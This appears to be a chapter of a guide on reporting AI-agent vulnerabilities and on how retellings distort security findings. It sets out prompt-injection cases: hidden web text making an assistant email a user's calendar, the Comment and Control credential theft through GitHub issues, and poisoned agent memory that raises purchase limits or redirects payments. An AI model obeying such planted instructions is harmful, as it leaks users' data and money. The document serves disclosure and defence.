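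A reporter must provide only six pieces of information: a reporter identifier, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the date. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields and may stay anonymous. Here is how Ben might complete the main fields for two invented products, Daybook and Planwise.

| Field | Ben's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Ben, with an email address for questions |
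| Affected systems | Daybook 4.1, phone app; Planwise 2.0, website |
| Already caused harm? | No, tested only on his own accounts |
| Open to malicious use? | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Resulting report type | Vulnerability |
| Date found | 9 November 2026 |
| Description | Hidden text on a web page can make the assistant email the user's calendar to a stranger without asking |
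| Impact | Loss of privacy |
| People affected | Users who let the assistant read web pages and send email |
| Severity | High |
| Steps and success rate | Default settings; 4 of 10 tries on Daybook, 1 of 10 on Planwise |
| Possible cause | Unknown; a missing confirmation step may contribute |
| Policy violated | Both vendors' rules on sharing personal data |
| Evidence | Screen recordings and logs, each with a short explanation |
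| Already public? | No |
| Publication plan | When both vendors have a fix, or after 90 days |
| Recipients | Both vendors and CERT/CC |

Much of this would help the people who triage the report. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, since the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most existing forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Of the 12 reporting systems that the researchers compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the finding is already public, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. Each vendor could use the success rates to decide how many times to try the attack.

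When Ben names the two products, the software suggests sending the report to their vendors, a coordinator and any relevant databases. He can send it to some or all of them, or download it and send it himself. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, so an attacker can't steal a central store of unrepaired flaws. It also produces a version of the report that other organisations' software can read and convert to their own formats.

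Vendors that receive the same report may still have different deadlines. If Daybook's maker fixes the flaw in a week and publishes an advisory, attackers may try the same trick on Planwise, whose maker needs three months. Somebody has to persuade the first vendor to wait or the second to hurry. That negotiation happens outside the form, but the form can be used to bring in CERT/CC, which has long experience of such negotiations.

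Easy reporting could also add to the flood of poor reports. The six compulsory fields don't include evidence that the attack works, so a single AI-written report could waste the time of dozens of organisations. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also warned about near-duplicate reports. A sensible rule would allow the short form for a report to one vendor, but require steps to reproduce the flaw for a report to several.

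Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CERT/CC. Some of them, who were security researchers, used early versions of the reporting system to report real flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for questions that an outsider can't answer. Several organisations have since committed to receiving reports through the system.

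That is good evidence that experts can use the form, but most of the organisations were North American or European, and the people who tested it already knew how to describe a flaw. The researchers did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, leaving that to later work. A fair trial would give half the finders the new form and the other half the existing ones, then count how many affected vendors received a report they could act on.

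## How accurately do findings survive retelling?

Even if Ben fills in every field of his report on Daybook and Planwise correctly, the people who pass it on may get it wrong. Comparing the finder's own page with the later versions, one claim at a time, shows whether they did. Aonan Guan's Comment and Control suits this comparison well because many outlets and websites retold it, some carefully and some not.

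### Comment and Control, claim by claim

Google's payment is the easiest claim to check. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* gives the sum as $1,337, and so does The Register's article of the same day, which ThreatCluster reproduces. The Next Web covered the same research but called the payment "undisclosed", and a summary on daily.dev, a news service for programmers, repeated that description.

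Guan published the amount Google paid, so anyone who writes that it was undisclosed probably got the story from The Next Web. The mistake makes nobody less safe, but it helps trace where people copied from. Scholars use shared mistakes in much the same way to work out which old manuscript a scribe copied.

Guan's affiliation changed in the retelling too. Guan is a security engineer at Wyze Labs, a home camera maker, according to *Cybersecurity expert shares real-world lessons on AI security risks*, Auburn University at Montgomery's account of a guest lecture. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's agent, then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University on the other two. The Register wrote that "he and a team from Johns Hopkins University" had discovered the pattern, which is accurate but easy to misread as meaning that Guan was part of that team.

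Rankiteo, which publishes security ratings of companies, cites The Register in *GitHub, Anthropic and Google* but misreads it, describing a Johns Hopkins group "led by Aonan Guan". Daily AI Bites' *BROKEN* (2026) also places Guan at the university. Google credited five people with the Gemini finding, but three of them (Neil Fendley, Senapati Diwangkara and Yinzhi Cao) are missing from both of these accounts and from those in SecurityWeek and The Next Web.

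The conditions for the attack matter more to readers than the credits do. Copilot does nothing with the malicious issue until someone assigns it to Copilot. The Register, SecurityWeek and The Next Web all reported this condition. Rankiteo left it out and wrote that simply opening a pull request or filing an issue could start the attack "without user interaction". Daily AI Bites wrote that the theft needs no human interaction, but then described a victim assigning the issue to Copilot.

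Fewer versions mentioned that GitHub, by default, keeps credentials away from outsiders' pull requests. OODA Loop included this condition, but the other five left it out. Guan may be partly to blame, because the post mentions the default only once, in a question-and-answer section after all the demonstrations.

Suppose Ana's employer had installed Anthropic's agent and never changed that setting. A stranger's pull request couldn't normally have reached its programmers' keys, but they wouldn't have learned this from any of those five accounts. Ben, whose settings did expose his key, would have got the right warning from all five. Leaving out the condition therefore caused false alarms but didn't hide the danger from anyone exposed to it.

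A finding's conditions are also more likely to be lost as the chain of retellings gets longer. If each writer has an 80% chance of keeping a condition, and each works only from the previous version, the condition survives three retellings about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Later writers can't restore a lost condition unless they go back to the finder.

One retelling described a different attack because the word "comment" has two meanings. SecurityWeek's headline described prompt injection "via Comments". On GitHub, a comment is a message posted under an issue or a pull request, but to programmers the word more often means a note inside a program that the computer ignores. A short post called *Comment and Control* has nearly the same headline but with "Code Comments", and describes an attack in which a coding assistant opens a file containing hostile notes.

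That attack is quite possible, so a reader has no reason to doubt the description. But the post's remedy, having vendors strip comments out of files before an agent reads them, would not stop an attack through a malicious pull request title. Ben might have cleaned up the files and still left the agent open to attack by strangers. Copying by software can be just as inaccurate. In ThreatCluster's copies of Guan's post and The Register's article, the word "comment" is missing almost everywhere, including from the name of the attack.

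### Researchers as criminals

Guan showed that an attacker could steal credentials, and reported no thefts by criminals. Daily AI Bites described the theft as already happening: "Your API keys are being harvested." It also said that millions of users were exposed, although Guan didn't count them. It said all three companies had known since October 2025, but GitHub didn't receive its report until February 2026. Its figures for the three payments are correct, so checking only those would not reveal these errors.

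The Next Web made a milder version of the same mistake. It criticised the vendors for staying silent about flaws "already being exploited in the wild" but named no attack. The criticism is still valid without the claim of exploitation.

Rankiteo's prose summary still describes researchers testing products, but the machine-readable record below it treats the research as a data breach. The record lists Guan and Johns Hopkins University under "threat actor", meaning the culprit. The explanation of the severity score refers to leaks of customer data, though nobody has reported any.

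A form designed for break-ins has a field for the culprit, and leaving it empty probably looked like an omission. But anyone searching such records for attacks on Anthropic would find Guan listed as an attacker. The page also links to Rankiteo's security ratings of the companies involved. If records like this one affect the ratings, a company that invites outside research could score worse than one that discourages it.

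Retelling can also make a finding sound less serious. On OffSeq's threat radar, an AI-written analysis of SecurityWeek's article rated the attack "medium severity", while Anthropic had rated the flaw in its own agent critical, at 9.4 out of 10. The analysis was right that nobody had reported real attacks. A single rating for three products can only be approximate, because the Copilot attack needed a person's help and the attack on Anthropic's agent needed a particular setting.

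SecurityWeek did the most to improve the story after publication. Its article first mentioned only that Anthropic had "implemented some mitigations". An update added Guan's explanation of how little the fixes by Google and Anthropic had changed. This was more useful to Ben than the rest of the article, because he learned from it that a new version alone wouldn't make him safe. Rankiteo's record mentions only "undisclosed fixes", which could lead him to think that updating was enough.

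| Version | Google's payment | Guan and Johns Hopkins | Must a person assign the issue to Copilot? | Real thefts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan's post | $1,337 | Worked with its researchers | Yes | None reported |
| The Register | $1,337 | Correct but ambiguous | Yes | None reported |
| SecurityWeek | $1,337 | Correct | Yes | None reported |
| The Next Web | "Undisclosed" | Not mentioned | Yes | Implied |
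| Rankiteo | $1,337 | Wrong | No | Filed as a breach |
| Daily AI Bites | $1,337 | Wrong | Both yes and no | Described as happening now |

### Two flaws under one name

Comment and Control at least remained one finding. *ASTELD* merged two when it gave the name ClawJacked to CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw's one-click flaw.

The two attacks are easy to confuse because in both, a malicious website takes over someone's OpenClaw agent through their browser. The real ClawJacked, which Oasis Security found, also went three weeks without a CVE number. Anyone who searched for one in that time could have found the number for a famous OpenClaw flaw with a very similar description and assumed it was ClawJacked's.

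Once two flaws share a name, later writers can attribute details of one to the other. For example, a writer might look up CVE-2026-25253, credit Oasis with finding it and say it was fixed in version 2026.2.25. Each detail would be true of one of the two flaws, so checking the details separately wouldn't expose the error. A reader would have to check that they all describe the same flaw, ideally in the vendor's advisory.

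*ASTELD*'s mix-up could lead an owner to stop at the earlier version, which doesn't fix both flaws. Naming the later version as the fix for both would have done little harm, because an owner who installs it is safe from both.

### From "up to" to "over"

Retellings often exaggerate numbers by dropping qualifiers. VentureBeat left out the "up to" in OX Security's estimate when it ran the headline *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX itself wrote "200K+" on its summary page, which turned the maximum into a minimum.

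"Up to 200,000" would still be true if the real number were 7,374, the number of public servers OX counted, but "over 200,000" would be false. The summary page also called all the servers exposed, though OX's estimate included installations that strangers may not be able to reach.

A journalist who quoted OX's summary page word for word would therefore have repeated an inflated number, and anyone who copied OX's list of flaws would have repeated its wrong CVE number for Jaaz.

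VPNCentral changed Adversa's "seemingly fixed" to "fixed" in its report on Claude Code's deny rules. Comparing the report with Adversa's page would reveal that change, but not that Adversa had relied on a changelog entry about a different tool. Comparing a retelling with the finder's page therefore shows how accurately people copied the finding, but someone still has to check whether the finding was right.

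### The procurement agent that nobody can name

One popular story has no original to check it against. Near the end of its article on Guan's research, The Next Web described a "documented case" involving a procurement agent, a program that approves a company's purchases. In that account, attackers altered the agent's memory, raising its recorded approval limit from $10,000 to $500,000. The agent then approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed.

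The Next Web named no company, date or source for this case. The previous sentence in the article is about Zenity's research into tools for building agents, so readers could easily assume that Zenity had documented the case.

The closest match is in *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, a marketing page from Stellar Cyber, which sells security monitoring. The page presents the story as a "real-world example from 2026". In it, an attacker spends three weeks sending a manufacturing company's agent helpful "clarifications" about what it may approve. The agent then treats anything under $500,000 as approvable without human review, and the attacker places $5 million in false orders across ten transactions. This version doesn't mention a $10,000 limit.

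The numbers don't quite fit, because ten orders that are each under $500,000 must total less than $5 million. Somebody could have rounded up from $4.99 million, but then nearly every order must have been just under the limit. Such round figures are more typical of an invented example than of a real fraud.

Stellar Cyber's dates also look unreliable. By 1 September 2026, the page already cited research dated November and December 2026. It also put a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup in September 2026, although Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* dates that fraud to early 2024. Most likely, somebody changed the years to make an older page look current. If so, we can't use the page's "2026" to date the procurement fraud.

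To explain how one faulty agent can mislead others, Stellar Cyber asks readers to imagine an agent that vouches for an attacker's front company, so that other agents order from the company and pay it. Further down the same page, it lists as a real breach a case in which an unnamed manufacturer lost $3.2 million in almost exactly this way. Real attacks do sometimes follow a predicted pattern, but since the page names neither the victim nor a source, the case may just be the hypothetical example retold as fact.

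It's unclear whether The Next Web took its story from this page. Stellar Cyber's teaser, *Top Agentic AI Security Threats*, was on the programmers' site DEV Community by 2 April 2026, about two weeks before Guan's research came out. But the teaser has only two sentences and doesn't mention procurement, so both companies may have used a third source.

The story gained detail as it was retold. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, Hughes says the false clarifications arrived in a series of emails from vendors and presents the case as one of three "documented attacks against production systems", but gives no source for it. The article also promotes a tool for limiting agents and offers readers a "workflow audit", which sounds like a paid service, so Hughes has something to gain from an alarming example.

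The other two attacks on Hughes's list are easier to assess. In one, an email gets an assistant to send out secret keys in 80% of trials. Hughes attributes this to researchers, so it was a demonstration. In the other, which Hughes lists as something that had happened, someone files a support ticket asking an agent to remember a new payment address for a supplier, and the agent then sends the money there. Stellar Cyber tells the same story as a hypothetical, introducing it with the words "Consider a practical scenario".

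No named victim, exact date or first report of the $5 million fraud can be found. The fraud may still have happened, since a company that lost money this way would have good reasons to keep quiet, and a consultant who investigated it might be allowed to describe it only in general terms. But a writer in that position could at least say who investigated and how they knew that someone had manipulated the agent. Without those details, the fraud should not be described as "documented".

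Even if the case is real, nobody has established how much money the company lost. All three versions give the value of the purchase orders but not the amount paid. A purchase order is a promise to buy, and before paying, many companies check that the goods have arrived and that the invoice matches the order. A false order could be caught by either check.

The story probably spreads because it is plausible. In an experiment with practice money, Patlan and colleagues showed that a false memory can make their ElizaOS bot send a payment to the wrong address. Someone who wants to warn a finance department about false memories can cite that experiment, which has a method and results, though it is less dramatic than a story about a missing $5 million.

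The OECD's entry on hidden web prompts also mentions losses without naming a victim or an amount. But Zscaler had found real criminals behind those prompts, whereas nobody has identified an attacker in the procurement story. The entry could have said, with good support, that criminals have tried to steal money using hidden prompts.

### What survived

The table sorts the main cases by type of error. Some cases involve more than one type, and The Next Web's mistake about Google's payment is a simple factual error that fits none of them.

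| Case | What survived | What changed | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, in Rankiteo | The products, the payments and the vendors' silence | Nobody needs to assign the issue to Copilot, and the finder is the culprit | Lost condition; demonstration told as an attack |
| Comment and Control, in the short post of that name | The three products | Messages on GitHub became notes in code | Merged with a different attack |
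| Clawdbot's exposed control pages, in Tenable's guide | The exposure itself | SlowMist got credit for a problem that Jamieson O'Reilly had already made public | Wrong credit |
| ClawJacked, in *ASTELD* | The name and the danger from websites | It acquired another flaw's CVE number | Merged events |
| OX's estimate, on OX's own summary page | The figure of 200,000 | A maximum became a minimum | Larger number |
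| Claude Code's deny rules, in VPNCentral | The flaw | "Seemingly fixed" became fixed | Lost condition |
| Procurement agent, in The Next Web and Hughes | $500,000 and $5 million | An anonymous example became a documented case | Possibly an illustration told as an attack |

Retellings almost always kept the product's name and the general danger. Most of the details that changed were ones a reader needs in order to act, such as which version to install, which setting matters and whether anyone has been attacked. A security team can use a weak source to learn that a product may have a problem, but should check the advisory or the finder's page before deciding what to do.

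The number of rows with errors doesn't show that most retellings contain errors. These cases stand out because something went wrong in them, and nobody collects the many short news items that got a finding right. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose findings at random, gather every retelling they could find, and check the same few claims in each. If they checked 100 independent retellings and found an important error in 20, the true rate would probably lie between about 12% and 28%. The estimate would be much less precise if the 100 retellings covered only five findings, because writers who share a source also repeat its mistakes.

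### Evidence from health news

No published study appears to have measured how accurately the press reports flaws in AI agents. The nearest good evidence comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) examined whether journalists or universities were responsible for exaggerated health stories.

Researchers collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories that followed. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper did. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims of cause and effect when the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on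 animals.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release didn't |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists exaggerated on their own, but not very often. Assuming that exaggerated and accurate press releases each led to the same number of stories on average, about seven in ten stories with exaggerated advice or causal claims followed a press release that was already exaggerated. For exaggerated claims about humans based on animal research, the share was more than eight in ten. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

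OX, on its summary page, and Adversa, in its "critical" title, both inflated their claims before any journalist saw them. Finders would probably improve accuracy more by stating a finding's conditions in the first paragraph than by complaining to every website that leaves them out. Even a careful finder can make an important condition easy to miss, as Guan did by mentioning GitHub's default setting near the end of the post.

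The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some research is tempting to exaggerate, and a press officer and a journalist could each have done so independently. The study also measures exaggeration against the scientific paper, so it doesn't count any in the paper itself. Papers have at least been through peer review, whereas a security company's blog post, which often serves as both paper and press release, usually hasn't.

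The setting differed in other ways too. Many finders sell protection against the flaws they report, whereas British universities don't sell cures for the diseases they study. The news stories date from 2011, before language models could rewrite an article in seconds. Sumner and colleagues measured only whether claims grew stronger, so their figures don't measure how often people credit the wrong finder, merge two flaws or wrongly tell readers to look for malicious notes in their code.
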